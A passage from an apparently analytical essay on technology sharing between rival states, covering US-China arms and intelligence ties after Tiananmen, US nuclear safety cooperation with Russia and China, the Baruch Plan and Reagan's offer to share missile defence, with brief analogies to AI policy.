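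The Pentagon was also worried about money. On 11 August, the assistant secretary of defence, Henry Rowen, wrote in a secret memorandum, *Update on China FMS Suspension* (Rowen, 1989), that a team was about to leave for Beijing to persuade the Chinese to make a payment by 1 September. Without it, the arms programmes would end for lack of funds. The team would say that deliveries could not resume, but would offer to let some Chinese engineers back into the project once China had paid. Rowen thought that China wanted to keep the programmes, and added that the United States did not want them to end either.

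Two months after suspending the sales, the United States was asking China to keep paying for equipment it would not promise to deliver. Five of the Chinese returned to Grumman on 2 October, which suggests that China had paid, and another 18 arrived later that month. A Pentagon spokesman said that delivery of the finished aircraft was a matter for the two governments.

In May 1990 China told the United States that it would not go beyond the development phase. Neither government gave China's reasons in public. The Los Angeles Times' *China Cancels U.S. Deal for Modernizing F-8 Jet* (1990) reports that people in the defence industry pointed to rising costs, which by some projections could have added as much as $200 million. One diplomat blamed the aircraft's small nose, which had too little room for the American equipment. The National Interest's *Why America Upgraded Chinese Fighter Jets With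 F-16 Parts* adds that each J-8II sent to Grumman had a different cockpit, so the company had to design a separate interface for each.

These problems would have made Peace Pearl less attractive whatever had happened in Beijing, but the suspension probably made the extra cost harder to accept. China would have had to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on production with no assurance that Washington would release the results. The suspension may also have strengthened the programme's Chinese opponents. Wang Hai, the air force commander, had overcome considerable resistance from more conservative leaders to seek American help, and some of the newspaper's sources suspected that internal politics contributed to the cancellation.

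### Why the listening posts survived

The intelligence partnership continued through the summer of 1989. Three weeks after the killings, The Washington Post ran Lardner and Smith's *Intelligence Ties Endure Despite U.S.-China Strain* (1989) on its front page. A later account, ThePrint's *How CIA & Chinese PLA joined hands in secret Cold War op* (2022), describes army trucks leaving Qitai every fortnight that summer and carrying hundreds of magnetic tapes 3,000 kilometres to Beijing, from where the tapes went to analysts in Albuquerque, New Mexico. ThePrint gives no source for these details, but the 1989 Post report supports its main point.

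The posts therefore outlasted the suspension of arms sales. It is less clear whether they also outlasted Peace Pearl. NPR Illinois describes a successful partnership of "a decade or so" after Turner inspected the posts at the end of 1980, which would mean it lasted until about 1990 or slightly later. According to one unconfirmed account, both posts were still operating in 1995. The exact details were still secret in 2022, when the CIA and the State Department had not answered requests for records from Jane Perlez, the journalist who reported the story.

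The stations probably survived mainly because closing them would have hurt the United States at once. They sent Washington data on Soviet missiles, and despite better relations with Moscow in 1989, those missiles and the need to verify arms agreements remained. Peace Pearl helped American security only indirectly, by strengthening a partner against the Soviet Union, so ending it did not deprive the Air Force of anything it used.

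There was also less public pressure to close the posts. The press had revealed them in 1981, but nobody could photograph Chinese officers there the way they could at a factory on Long Island. Closing the posts would have done little to show American voters that Bush was punishing Beijing, whereas suspending arms sales did show them. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that his administration was still citing the 1989 sanctions in 1991, when it asked Congress not to change China's trading terms.

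Bush wanted to limit the damage. Within weeks of the killings he secretly sent his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, and the deputy secretary of state, Lawrence Eagleburger, to Beijing, a trip that became public only that December, according to the Los Angeles Times (1989). He could hardly have repaired relations with China while ending the part of them most directly useful to him.

### Revulsion or a weaker Soviet threat

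The Soviet threat that had brought Washington and Beijing together was fading when the killings took place. Chinese leaders had begun to find it less pressing in the early 1980s. In mid-May 1989 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, visited Beijing to end three decades of estrangement, and he left less than three weeks before the shooting began there. In *Sino-Soviet Relations* (1989), an analysis written a week before his visit, the CIA expected the summit to reduce the near-term military threat to China and strengthen China's bargaining position with Washington.

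The suspension was a response to the killings. Bush ordered it within two days of them, but had taken no such step after the summit. China cancelled Peace Pearl eleven months later, even though it had managed to get its engineers back into the project. Revulsion at the killings does not explain that decision. By then China had less need of an interceptor to use against Soviet aircraft, and the price was rising. The weaker Soviet threat probably mattered more in China's decision than it had in Washington's, although doubts about delivery after the killings also contributed.

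Americans also had less reason to rescue the programme. In February 1990, *The Future of US-China Relations* in The Christian Science Monitor argued against basing policy on "outdated strategic rationales from the 1970s." The Heritage Foundation's *Assessing the Renewed U.S. Contact with China* defended Bush's approach but conceded that it was no longer right to talk of playing China against Moscow. If the Soviet threat had been as strong as in 1979, the administration might have worked harder to guarantee delivery, and Congress might have allowed it to do so.

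The survival of the posts only partly separates the two causes. If revulsion alone had determined American policy, the posts should also have closed in June 1989. But a weaker Soviet threat affected the two programmes differently. China could manage with fewer modern interceptors if a Soviet attack became unlikely, while the United States needed to know what Soviet missiles could do as long as they existed.

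Growing ideological divergence does not explain the break with China well. The Communist Party already ruled the country when Deng visited the CIA, and was just as hostile to liberal democracy. The killings gave Americans a reason to care more about a difference they had accepted for ten years. They also changed Americans' opinion of Deng, whom many had seen as a reformer.

Iran is a much clearer case of ideological change ending an arms relationship. Clerics who opposed the United States replaced a monarch who had been its close ally, and the new government cancelled its orders before Washington imposed an embargo. Mehrl's finding that existing suppliers rarely lose orders under new leaders does not hold for a revolution this complete. Even so, the two governments kept discussing the F-14s for months afterwards, and the final break came only after the seizure of the embassy.

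### How much leverage spare parts gave

The embargo limited what Iran could do with its F-14s, more so as parts wore out. But Iran had 79 aircraft, a stock of parts and trained mechanics, so it could keep a shrinking number flying by stripping the others for parts. A country with five aircraft and no reserves would have had to stop flying much sooner. A country that relied on hosted access to an AI model would also lose the use of it much sooner after a cutoff, because it would have no machine of its own to repair.

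Weakening the fleet was also easier than changing Iran's policy. Iran fought Iraq until 1988 without making peace with the United States, and it obtained some American arms during the war by bargaining over hostages. It needed the F-14s badly, but its leaders considered the concessions required to restore normal supplies too great. To influence a government through spare parts, a supplier has to ask for something the government values less than the equipment.

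The United States had delivered so little to China that it could still withhold nearly everything, but this gave it little influence because the Chinese air force had not come to depend on the American electronics. China could develop its own version of the J-8II, and it later bought fighters, submarines and a guided missile destroyer from Russia. It could cancel Peace Pearl and lose mainly the money and time already spent.

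A supplier therefore tends to have two kinds of leverage at different times. Before delivery, it can withhold the technology, but the receiver can still do without it. Once the technology is delivered, the receiver may depend on the supplier for parts, though it can ration them, find substitutes and keep using the equipment for years. Iran's large order of spares made the aircraft worth buying, but also gave Iran time to learn to manage without American support.

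The exchange at the listening posts was more balanced. As with the German and Soviet armies in the 1920s, either side would have lost something it was still receiving if it had ended the arrangement. Washington could have stopped maintaining the stations in June 1989, and Beijing could have withheld the tapes when Bush froze China's arms orders, but both kept the stations running.

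## American sharing of nuclear safety technology with Moscow, Beijing and Islamabad

The listening posts in western China helped the United States watch a common enemy. American officials have also had to decide whether to help rivals safeguard nuclear weapons that might one day be aimed at the United States. They helped the Soviet Union in the early 1960s and Russia from the 1990s, but refused China and Pakistan key parts of that help.

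### Reasons to help and reasons to refuse

An accidental nuclear explosion during a crisis could start a war, because the government that suffered it might think it was under attack. An unauthorized launch could do the same. Safety devices guard against accidents, and one kind senses a weapon's motion and can tell normal flight from a fall off a loading truck. The best-known security device, meant to prevent misuse, is the permissive action link, a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters a code. A mutinous officer who seized a locked warhead would still need the code, which the country's leaders can keep to themselves.

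Harold Agnew, who directed Los Alamos in the 1970s, thought the United States should help any country that "joins the club" get these locks, and his examples included China and Iran. But such help could look like approval of nuclear weapons and encourage other countries to build them. A government that worries less about accidents and mutinies may also take more risks with its arsenal. Specialists who explain how to make a warhead safe may reveal how their own warheads work. A president who helps a rival's nuclear forces will also have to defend the decision at home.

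One answer is to share safety but not capability, a distinction that RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) also applies to AI. The distinction is clear for a better storeroom lock but less so for an explosive that resists going off in a fire, because that explosive becomes part of the bomb.

### Ding's four cases

Most earlier studies explained a country's decision to share or withhold nuclear safety technology by its motives, chiefly the political cost and the risk of spreading nuclear weapons. Ding (2024), in *Keep your enemies safer*, argues that the complexity of the technology also matters. Basic techniques can be passed on with little contact, but complex ones depend on tacit knowledge, so specialists from the two countries have to work together closely. Each side then has to trust that the other is not using the meetings to collect secrets. According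 to Ding, scientists build this trust through extensive technical cooperation, and without that trust they cannot pass on their skill while protecting sensitive information.

Ding tests the theory on four cases, using archives and interviews with senior participants. The United States shared basic techniques with the Soviet Union between 1961 and 1963. It shared complex ones with Russia between 1994 and 2007, but withheld them from China between 1990 and 1999 and from Pakistan between 1998 and 2003.

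The United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Cuba in October 1962, yet in this period Americans gave the Soviets information about permissive action links, which are coded locks that can block the use of a weapon. Sharing this simple idea required little trust, because once Soviet engineers knew such locks were possible, they could work out how to fit them to their own weapons, and neither side had to show the other a warhead. The Soviet Union was America's main ideological opponent, so ideological hostility did not rule out this kind of help.

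Pakistan first tested nuclear weapons in May 1998 and had no history of working with American weapons designers, so the American refusal to share safety technology with it fits Ding's theory. But political motives explain the refusal equally well. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognizes as nuclear powers only countries that tested before 1967, and helping Pakistan straight after its tests would have looked like a reward. The United States was still withholding the technology in 2003, two years after Pakistan became its partner in the war in Afghanistan. Better political relations were therefore not enough, but the case cannot show whether trust between scientists or a legal way to help was missing.

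China and Russia make a better comparison, because the United States was deciding about the same kinds of technology in the same decade.

### How American and Russian weapons scientists began to cooperate

When the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, Russia inherited a huge nuclear complex that it could barely afford to run. Congress had just created the Nunn-Lugar programme, named after the two senators who sponsored it, to help secure and dismantle Soviet weapons. The weapons laboratories began their own exchanges in 1992, when Hecker, then director of Los Alamos, first visited its Russian counterparts.

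The scientists soon wanted to discuss warhead safety, but no agreement between their governments allowed it. CISAC's *U.S.-Russian teamwork kept nuclear weapons safe* describes how officials prepared for formal negotiations while letting the laboratories exchange sensitive but unclassified information at four symposia. The formal agreement on warhead safety and security followed on 16 December 1994, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Weapons*. By then the scientists had been meeting for more than two years, so cooperation came before the sharing of complex technology, as Ding's theory requires.

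The Center for Nonproliferation Studies published a Russian list of safety projects completed between 1995 and 2008. It includes a "smart container" for storing and moving nuclear material and several kinds of seal. Twelve Russian patents protect the seal designs. The Americans also benefited directly. In the Belfer Center's *Rebuilding U.S.-Russian Nuclear Security Cooperation*, Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist at Harvard, recalls that in the 1990s Russian experts found a fault in American software for tracking nuclear material that could make some of the material disappear from the records.

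Hecker (2023) writes in *Epilogue* that none of the West's fears about the Russian nuclear complex came true. No weapons were stolen, sold or diverted, and little nuclear material went missing. Hecker helped lead this work, and nobody can say how much material would have gone missing without it. But Russia's disorder in 1992 made those fears reasonable.

Russia's experience with nuclear testing, as well as trust, made it easier to help than China. The Soviet Union had carried out 715 nuclear tests and the United States 1,054, whereas China had carried out about 45. Hecker says that the Americans worked with the Russians as peers but that China would clearly have had more to learn. A careless remark about warhead design would probably have helped China more than Russia, however well the scientists knew each other.

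### China asks for locks

In January 1979 Agnew met a physicist called K. C. Wang at a banquet in Washington and told him his main interest was defence science. Agnew did not know that this was Wang Ganchang, the Dubna physicist who had worked on China's bomb. The meeting led to an invitation to China, and in 1982 Agnew, by then a private citizen, became the first Westerner to visit Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site.

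His hosts let him walk through the tunnels and take home rock samples, which he gave to Los Alamos to analyse. They also asked for help with permissive action links. Agnew took the request to Washington, where Energy Department officials refused it, saying the NPT did not allow such help. This argument was weaker for China than it would later be for Pakistan, because China had tested a bomb in 1964 and the treaty therefore counts it as a nuclear power. The treaty's ban on helping a country make nuclear weapons is meant to stop them spreading to countries outside that group.

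The refusal came eight years before the period Ding studies. American and Chinese weapons scientists had hardly begun to meet, so a lack of trust may have contributed, but the officials cited legal reasons.

Contacts then grew, largely through Yang Fujia, a physicist at Fudan University in Shanghai with close ties to the weapons programme. In 1988 he brought five weapons scientists to Los Alamos, including Yu Min, known as the father of China's hydrogen bomb. The Tiananmen protests delayed a return visit, but in June 1990, a year after President Bush froze arms sales to China, five Americans saw the Lop Nur test site and the main weapons institute at Mianyang. Three of them had links to American intelligence analysis, and Hecker says the Chinese knew that only the other two were full-time weapons scientists. The United States was less open. When Chinese visitors asked to see the Nevada test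 site in 1994, the Energy Department refused.

These contacts gave the Americans a rare view of a secretive programme. Hecker and his colleagues concluded in May 1994 that China had built its warheads mainly to be reliable and depended on careful handling to keep them safe. The warheads apparently lacked one-point safety, so an accidental detonation at a single point in the conventional explosive could cause a nuclear explosion. They also seemed to lack explosives that resist accidental detonation.

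Hecker visited Mianyang that October with four colleagues. Their hosts were candid on many subjects but did not tell them that China was carrying out a nuclear test at Lop Nur that week. Hecker learned of it much later. He cites the Harvard researcher Hui Zhang, who found that the test demonstrated principles for a new generation of warheads, which would later allow China to put several on one missile.

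The Chinese scientists had told Hecker that they needed a few more tests before signing a test ban, to make their weapons safer. Zhang's history partly supports them, since a test in July 1996 demonstrated the safer explosives. But the same test series also produced smaller, lighter warheads. China could improve safety and capability together, so an American who helped make its weapons safer might easily have helped make them more capable too.

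### How Washington limited the exchange

Hecker wanted to start with basic science, build trust and then move on to weapons safety, much as the laboratories had done with Russia. In July 1994 the State Department approved an exchange with China but limited the first projects to preventing the spread of nuclear weapons and keeping track of nuclear material. Officials from six government bodies supervised the work. Many in Washington worried about Chinese espionage and possible Chinese links to the missile and nuclear programmes of Pakistan and North Korea.

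Joint American and Chinese projects began in 1997. In June 1998 specialists from both countries spent a week at a civilian institute in Beijing demonstrating how to guard and account for nuclear material. By then Los Alamos had lost its close contact with the Chinese weapons designers.

Ding's theory fits these events, since American and Chinese scientists never built the technical relationship needed to share complex technology. But Hecker's account suggests that they failed to build it largely because American officials would not let them. Political distrust limited the contact through which the scientists might have come to trust each other. The theory may therefore explain why Washington could not have shared complex devices with China in 1998 even if it had wanted to, but explaining why the two sides had so little contact still requires the older theory based on motives.

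### The espionage allegations

In 1995 a Chinese man walked into a CIA office in Taiwan with evidence that China had detailed information on the W88, the warhead on an American submarine-launched missile. China also had information on six other American warheads. Investigators suspected that the information came from the Energy Department's laboratories.

A House committee chaired by Christopher Cox, a Republican, took up the matter in 1998 while investigating leaks of missile technology from American satellite companies. Its report, first issued in classified form in January 1999, concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American nuclear weapons. In March, The New York Times reported a breach at Los Alamos, and within two days the government announced that it had fired Wen Ho Lee, a scientist there. Prosecutors never charged Lee with espionage, and he pleaded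 guilty to one count of mishandling secret information. The judge apologized to him, although Hecker considers his security violations egregious.

In April 1999, an expert panel led by Admiral David Jeremiah agreed that China had obtained secrets through espionage and had probably used them to speed up its work. But it thought China had more likely used them to inform its own designs than to copy American warheads, and it found no sign that they had yet changed China's deployed forces. It also urged the government to assess the value of contacts between the laboratories rather than simply abandon them.

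Hecker emphasizes that nobody has proved the accusations of Chinese espionage at Los Alamos. He ran the laboratory from 1986 to 1997, so his own reputation is at stake. Still, the joint projects could not have been the source of the W88 leak, because China had the information at least two years before the projects began. The earlier visits remain a possible source, though Hecker gives no evidence that anyone passed on secrets during them.

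American agencies and Congress strongly discouraged further contact with the Energy Department's laboratories after the Cox Report, but it was the Chinese government that formally ended it. In 2004 Hu Side, a former head of China's weapons academy, told Hecker that he wanted to resume contact. General Qian Shaojun, who oversaw Chinese nuclear weapons research, insisted on an official letter saying that past cooperation had been "legal and mutually beneficial." Linton Brooks, who ran the American nuclear weapons agency, could get the Bush administration to accept "legal" but not "mutually beneficial."

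The Cox Report's effect in China helps explain Qian's demand, which might otherwise seem petty. The Chinese media repeated the report's claims, and many people came to believe that the scientists they honoured for building the bomb had stolen it. Hu told Hecker that the report had hurt both him and Qian personally. American officials could not be seen to reject the report's view of the exchange. People in both governments wanted to cooperate again, but the dispute that stopped them was about reputation and domestic politics, and neither side mentioned communism or democracy.

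Civilian cooperation resumed more easily. The United States and China improved protection at 11 facilities holding radioactive material near the sites of the 2008 Beijing Olympics, and a nuclear security training centre they had planned together opened outside Beijing in 2016. NTI (2026) reports that competition between the two governments has since derailed their official work on nuclear security, although experts from both countries met at the centre in July 2026.

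### What China learned

Hecker thinks the Chinese scientists wanted to know how Americans organized nuclear research more than they wanted the details of any warhead. In 2004 Hu told him that only about 100 of the weapons academy's 20,000 employees worked on guarding nuclear material and related tasks. The academy was much more interested in basic science, where American help would save it money.

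It later rebuilt itself as a modern research laboratory, apparently on the American model, with powerful lasers, X-ray machines and supercomputers. It also opened a graduate school, partly to preserve the tacit knowledge of the generation that had tested bombs.

If scientists need years of contact before they can discuss complex safety devices, the receiver's scientists will spend those years learning how the giver's laboratories work. This is the most serious difficulty with sharing safety but not capability. Secrecy rules can keep a warhead drawing out of a meeting, but they cannot easily hide good experimental methods or the way a laboratory trains its staff. But Chinese scientists also learned these things at American universities and from published research, so ending the laboratory exchange did little to stop them. It also deprived the Americans of one of their few sources of information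 about the Chinese programme.

China could also turn to Russia. Chinese and Russian weapons institutes began working together in 1992, about three decades after Khrushchev withdrew his specialists, and were still doing so in 2020. Russian sources describe work on science relevant to nuclear weapons, with little mention of security or safety. Hecker and his colleagues suspected in 1994 that Russia had already helped China with permissive action links. If so, the American refusal had only changed who supplied the technology. The two countries stopped sharing nuclear technology while both were communist and resumed after Russia had abandoned communism. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that ideology decides whether such sharing lasts.

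### Why Russia ended American help

The main Nunn-Lugar agreement was due to expire in June 2013. In October 2012 the Russian deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said Russia was not satisfied with it because the country now had far more money of its own. He wanted "normal, peer-to-peer collaboration," The Moscow Times (2012) reported. By the Russian Foreign Ministry's count, the United States had spent about $5 billion in Russia under the programme since 1992.

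Ryabkov also suggested that the agreement gave Washington access to sensitive information about Russian weapons, according to the environmental group Bellona. A Russian Foreign Ministry source told TASS that Moscow did not oppose cooperation but wanted a new agreement based on equal rights.

In June 2013 the two governments agreed on a narrower arrangement that ended American work with the Russian defence ministry but let the Energy Department continue working with Rosatom, the state nuclear corporation. By then the Americans had finished substantial improvements at warhead storage sites, but planned work on training, testing and maintenance never happened. In September the two governments signed a further agreement on nuclear research. Russia was evidently still willing to work with the United States on terms it found less humiliating.

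In March 2014, Russia annexed Crimea from Ukraine, and the following month the United States suspended cooperation on nuclear energy and science. The Arms Control Association's *Most U.S.-Russian Nuclear Work Ends* (2015) reports that in December Russian officials told American officials that joint work at Rosatom's sites would end. American-funded security improvements remained unfinished at eight sites with weapons-usable material, although an Energy Department spokesman said that Russia itself would pay for the planned work. Also in December, Congress voted to withhold the $92.3 million the department had requested for securing nuclear material in Russia.

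Bunn noted in the Belfer Center's *Russia puts positive spin on nuclear security cooperation* that Rosatom blamed the American sanctions for the interruption. He told PRI (2015) that, with relations frozen over Ukraine, Russian leaders could no longer defend the idea that a weak Russia needed American help. The dates support his view that the new conflict and an older resentment both contributed. Resentment of Russia's junior position had narrowed the programme by 2013, but much of the Rosatom work was due to run until 2018 and would probably have continued without the war in Ukraine.

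The evidence that ideology ended the work is weaker. Bellona notes that Russia refused to renew the Nunn-Lugar agreement only weeks after the Kremlin had moved against an American organization that promoted democracy. Russian leaders may therefore have feared American political influence, much as Haas would predict. But Moscow signed two more nuclear agreements with Washington the following year. Ideology may have mattered indirectly, if fear of a democratic Ukraine contributed to Russia's decision to seize Crimea, but the nuclear negotiations cannot show whether it did.

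Russia's recovery led it to give up its nuclear agreement with the United States. Growing strength had instead helped Britain get a better one. Russia had become better able to pay its own bills, but most of the programme still treated it as a recipient of aid. Bunn proposed replacing this aid relationship with joint research, visits to each other's sites and confidential advice in both directions. That might have survived Russian resentment, but in 2014 it would still have needed approval from two governments in open conflict over Ukraine.

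In October 2016 Russia suspended its 2013 research agreement with the United States. American and Russian specialists had worked together for more than twenty years, but the trust that Ding considers essential for starting such an exchange could not keep this one going. Russia said it had not terminated the agreement because it wanted to be able to resume cooperation when relations allowed, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Russia suspends cooperation agreement with the United States* (2016).

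## American offers to share atomic energy in 1946 and missile defence in 1983–1986

The United States twice offered Moscow a share in a technology that might decide a war. In 1946, when it already had the bomb, it proposed putting atomic energy under an international authority. Between 1983 and 1986, President Ronald Reagan offered to share the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a planned shield against nuclear missiles that was still a research project. Neither offer led to an agreement.

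### The Baruch Plan

According to *The Manhattan Project*, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two of the officials who ran American wartime research, believed in September 1944 that the country's lead in atomic weapons would last no more than three or four years. They thought only an international agreement against secret research and surprise attack could keep the country safe after that. If they were right, it made sense to trade the lead while it still had value.

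The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer did the most to shape the Acheson–Lilienthal report of March 1946, which set out a plan for such an agreement. *Baruch Plan* explains that the report proposed an international body to own nuclear technology and develop its peaceful uses, rather than a ban on nuclear weapons. Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised several presidents, turned the report into an American proposal and added penalties for violations. He presented it to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946, in the speech published as *The Baruch Plan* (1946).

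Baruch's authority would own or manage every atomic activity that could endanger world security, and would license and inspect the rest. It would control the world's uranium and thorium. It alone could research atomic explosives, because Baruch thought it could detect misuse only if it knew more than any government. Ownership would also make inspection easier, because any dangerous plant run by someone else would be illegal and inspectors would not have to determine its purpose.

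Under the plan, the authority would spread its plants around the world and eventually receive all the American know-how for producing atomic energy. Baruch acknowledged the danger. A country starting from nothing might need several years to build a bomb, but one that seized a plant on its own territory might need only 12 months, or less if it had prepared in secret. He therefore wanted swift and certain punishment for violations. The Soviet Union, the United States, Britain, France and China could each veto penalties in the UN Security Council, and Baruch insisted that they give up that power in atomic cases.

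The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the control system was working and the penalties were in place. It would release information in stages. Baruch also made the whole commitment subject to American "constitutional processes," so Congress would have a say. The Senate had just passed the bill that became the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which barred sharing such secrets even with Britain.

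### Which side would have to act first

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Governments would sign a convention banning the production and use of atomic weapons, and within three months of its taking effect they would destroy all existing bombs, which only the United States had. Each government would punish violations under its own laws, and the commission would work on international controls separately.

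The two plans differ most in what each side would have held if the process had broken down halfway, and each government proposed an order of steps that put most of the risk on the other. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would probably have let foreign surveyors map its uranium and would have placed its own atomic work under the authority while the United States still had its bombs. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before any inspector could tell whether Soviet scientists were still trying to build one.

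The Americans would have kept an advantage even under Gromyko's plan, because engineers who had built bombs could build them again much faster than another country could build its first. Under Baruch's plan, Soviet engineers could have gained similar experience only by working for the authority, so Moscow would have given up its chance to catch up in return for an American promise.

Gromyko rejected the American plan in a closed UN meeting on 24 July. Nuremberg.Media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021) says one reason was that the new body would decide by majority vote, outside the Security Council's control, and the United States clearly had the majority. The commission's vote in December supports the point about the majority, since ten of its twelve members approved a report based on Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained.

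The plan might have failed even with a fairer order of steps. The Soviet documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the negotiations closely but did not necessarily believe that an agreement was possible or desirable. Soviet scientists were already working on a bomb with the help of information from Klaus Fuchs and other spies. The Americans were offering knowledge that Moscow had already partly stolen, and asking it to stop its own programme in exchange. Stalin might have preferred an agreement that let the Soviet programme continue until the American bombs were gone, but Washington was very unlikely to accept one.

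### Reagan's offer at Geneva

In March 1983 Reagan announced missile-defence research into whether lasers, particle beams or other devices, some of them in space, could destroy missiles in flight. Within days he told reporters that a future president might offer the same defence to the Soviet Union.

Reagan's offer to share missile defences was meant to calm Soviet leaders, who worried that the United States might strike first and then use a shield to stop the few Soviet missiles that survived. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 tightly limited both countries' missile defences, on the theory that neither would attack if it could not block the other's retaliation. Reagan argued that if both countries had the shield, neither could gain from striking first. According to the Nuclear Museum, his secretary of state, George Shultz, later wrote that the prospect of American science "turned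 on" had genuinely alarmed the Soviets. No shield existed yet, so they were reacting to a lead they expected the United States to gain.

Reagan met the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, in Geneva in November 1985. According to the notes of their second session in the State Department's *Cold War* (1985), Reagan said that the two countries should share missile defence technology if it worked, and that neither should deploy it before the other did. While the two leaders were out of the room, the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Georgy Korniyenko, asked whether the next president would think the same way. He said that in 10 or 15 years the weapons would exist and there would be no way back. Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, conceded that no administration could bind later ones, but pointed out that the two countries had continued to observe an arms treaty after it expired.

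That reassurance lasted about six months. In May 1986 Reagan announced that the United States would no longer observe the limits in the SALT agreements, the 1970s arms accords that McFarlane probably had in mind. Reagan blamed Soviet violations, perhaps rightly, but Soviet leaders had now seen an American commitment lapse without a change of president.

Gorbachev raised a different objection in a private talk with Reagan, also recorded in the State Department's *Cold War* (1985). He asked why Moscow should believe the American promise to share when Washington did not believe the Soviet promise never to use nuclear weapons first. Reagan offered to sign an agreement that neither country would keep a monopoly on defences. But Reagan had just remarked, about the Soviet promise, that he and Gorbachev might not always be there, and his own promise had the same weakness.

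The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1985) records that when they argued again the next day, Gorbachev asked with some emotion why Reagan would not believe that the Soviet Union would never attack. Reagan answered that no individual could ask Americans to rely on his personal faith instead of a sound defence. Gorbachev could have given almost the same reason for refusing Reagan's offer to share missile defence, but he replied that the United States did not share its most advanced technology even with its allies, as British officials had learned in 1946.

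### Reykjavik

Reagan then tried to make the offer more concrete. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on a June 1986 White House meeting includes his guidance to officials. Each country would invite the other to watch its tests. Once the tests showed that a system worked, its owner would share it, and both countries would deploy defences in step with cuts in ballistic missiles.

At Reykjavik, on 11 October 1986, Reagan offered to commit the United States by treaty to sharing the benefits of missile defence. Gorbachev said he could not take the offer seriously, according to the National Security Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986). He said Washington would not let the Soviet Union have oil-drilling equipment, automatic machinery or even "milk factories," and that giving away the products of high technology would take a "second American Revolution," which would not happen. Reagan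 answered that he would give up the project himself if he thought others would not receive its benefits. A contemporary press account, the Los Angeles Times' *Reagan's Parting Shot*, also describes Gorbachev complaining about oil and gas technology.

Gorbachev had good reason to doubt Reagan's promise to share missile defence. Western governments had restricted technology sales to communist countries since 1950, and since 1974 Washington had barred the sale of its most powerful computers to them. A shield against thousands of warheads would have needed very fast computers, so to keep the promise, a later American government would have had to drop controls that Reagan's government was still enforcing.

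Gorbachev also had little interest in a shield. He told Reagan that the Soviet Union would not build one and would answer SDI by other means. He wanted to keep the American programme within the ABM Treaty while both countries cut their missiles.

The summit failed over that point. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986) for the final session shows how close the two leaders came to agreement. Both would halve their strategic weapons by the end of 1991, and neither would withdraw from the ABM Treaty for ten years. The Americans proposed eliminating all offensive ballistic missiles by the end of 1996, after which either side could deploy defences. Gorbachev wanted to eliminate bombers too, and Reagan said he would not mind if they got rid of all nuclear weapons. But Gorbachev insisted that work on space defences stay in the laboratory for those ten years, and Reagan refused.

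In the same session Reagan again promised to make the shield available, then said it might be too expensive to build. If Gorbachev had expected to receive it, he would have had much less reason to care where the Americans tested it.

### Why the promise was hard to believe

Reagan was promising to share defences that would not be ready until the mid-1990s at the earliest, so Moscow had no deliveries against which to test his promise. Yet the Soviet Union would have had to start scrapping missiles almost at once. Khrushchev's promise to give China a model bomb was easier to test, because the model existed and Chinese officials could see within a year or so that it was not coming. Some now propose a joint AI laboratory, partly to avoid the long wait that Reagan's offer involved by sharing results as they appear.

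The United States could also have shared a missile shield and kept a better one for itself. Reagan spoke at various times of sharing the "benefits" of defence, the research findings and the system itself, which are very different things. A government could hand over years of research and still withhold its latest sensors and software. It would have had a strong reason to do so, since an engineer who knows exactly how a shield works can more easily find a way through it. Soviet officials had made the same kind of choice when they taught China the 1951 bomb. Baruch's plan dealt with this problem better than Reagan's offer, because only the international authority could have developed atomic explosives and no country could lawfully have kept a superior design.

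Reagan would leave office in January 1989, long before any shield was ready. A treaty would have bound his successors more firmly than a speech, but even the ABM Treaty allowed either party to withdraw on six months' notice, as President George W. Bush did in 2002. Korniyenko feared that a later president would build the shield and refuse to share it, while Reagan's advisers feared that one would cancel it. In June 1986 Shultz told Reagan that the key aim was "how to lock in SDI" for later administrations, and Reagan thought a treaty on sharing would do this.

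The order of steps was fairer than in 1946, because both countries would have scrapped their missiles together. But the obvious Soviet response to a shield was to build more missiles, as Gorbachev had said in Geneva, and by 1996 the Soviet Union would have given up that option. If the United States had then kept the shield to itself, the Soviet Union would have had nothing left to withhold in return and would have needed years to rebuild its missile force.

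Accepting such an offer requires great confidence that it will be honoured. Suppose that a shared shield would leave the Soviet Union slightly better off, a gain of 1, and that facing an unshared shield without missiles would be a loss of 9. If *p* is the probability that the Americans keep their promise, accepting makes sense only when *p* × 1 is greater than (1 − *p*) × 9, so *p* must be above 0.9. The numbers are invented, but risking disaster for a small gain always requires near certainty. Gorbachev could have thought Reagan was probably sincere and still refused. *The Reykjavik File* (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2006) reports that Georgy Arbatov, a Soviet adviser at Reykjavik, told the American negotiators that their position required "an exceptional level of trust."

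### Sincerity, secrecy and ideology

Reagan very likely meant what he said. He gave his officials the same instructions in private, where he had no Soviet audience to impress, and told them he believed the Soviets genuinely feared a first strike. Savranskaya and Blanton call the offer apparently sincere and ask what would have happened if Gorbachev had accepted it. They think Washington would have come under pressure to deliver, with strong public support but fierce resistance from the military and foreign-policy establishment.

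The rest of the government probably would not have followed Reagan. In a message about his July 1986 letter to Gorbachev, which the State Department has since published, a White House official stressed that SDI was not a bargaining chip and that any new agreement would have to accommodate the American programme. After Reykjavik, the Joint Chiefs of Staff warned that giving up ballistic missiles would require much more spending on conventional forces. Since the military was so reluctant to lose these missiles, it is unlikely to have wanted to help Moscow defend against them.

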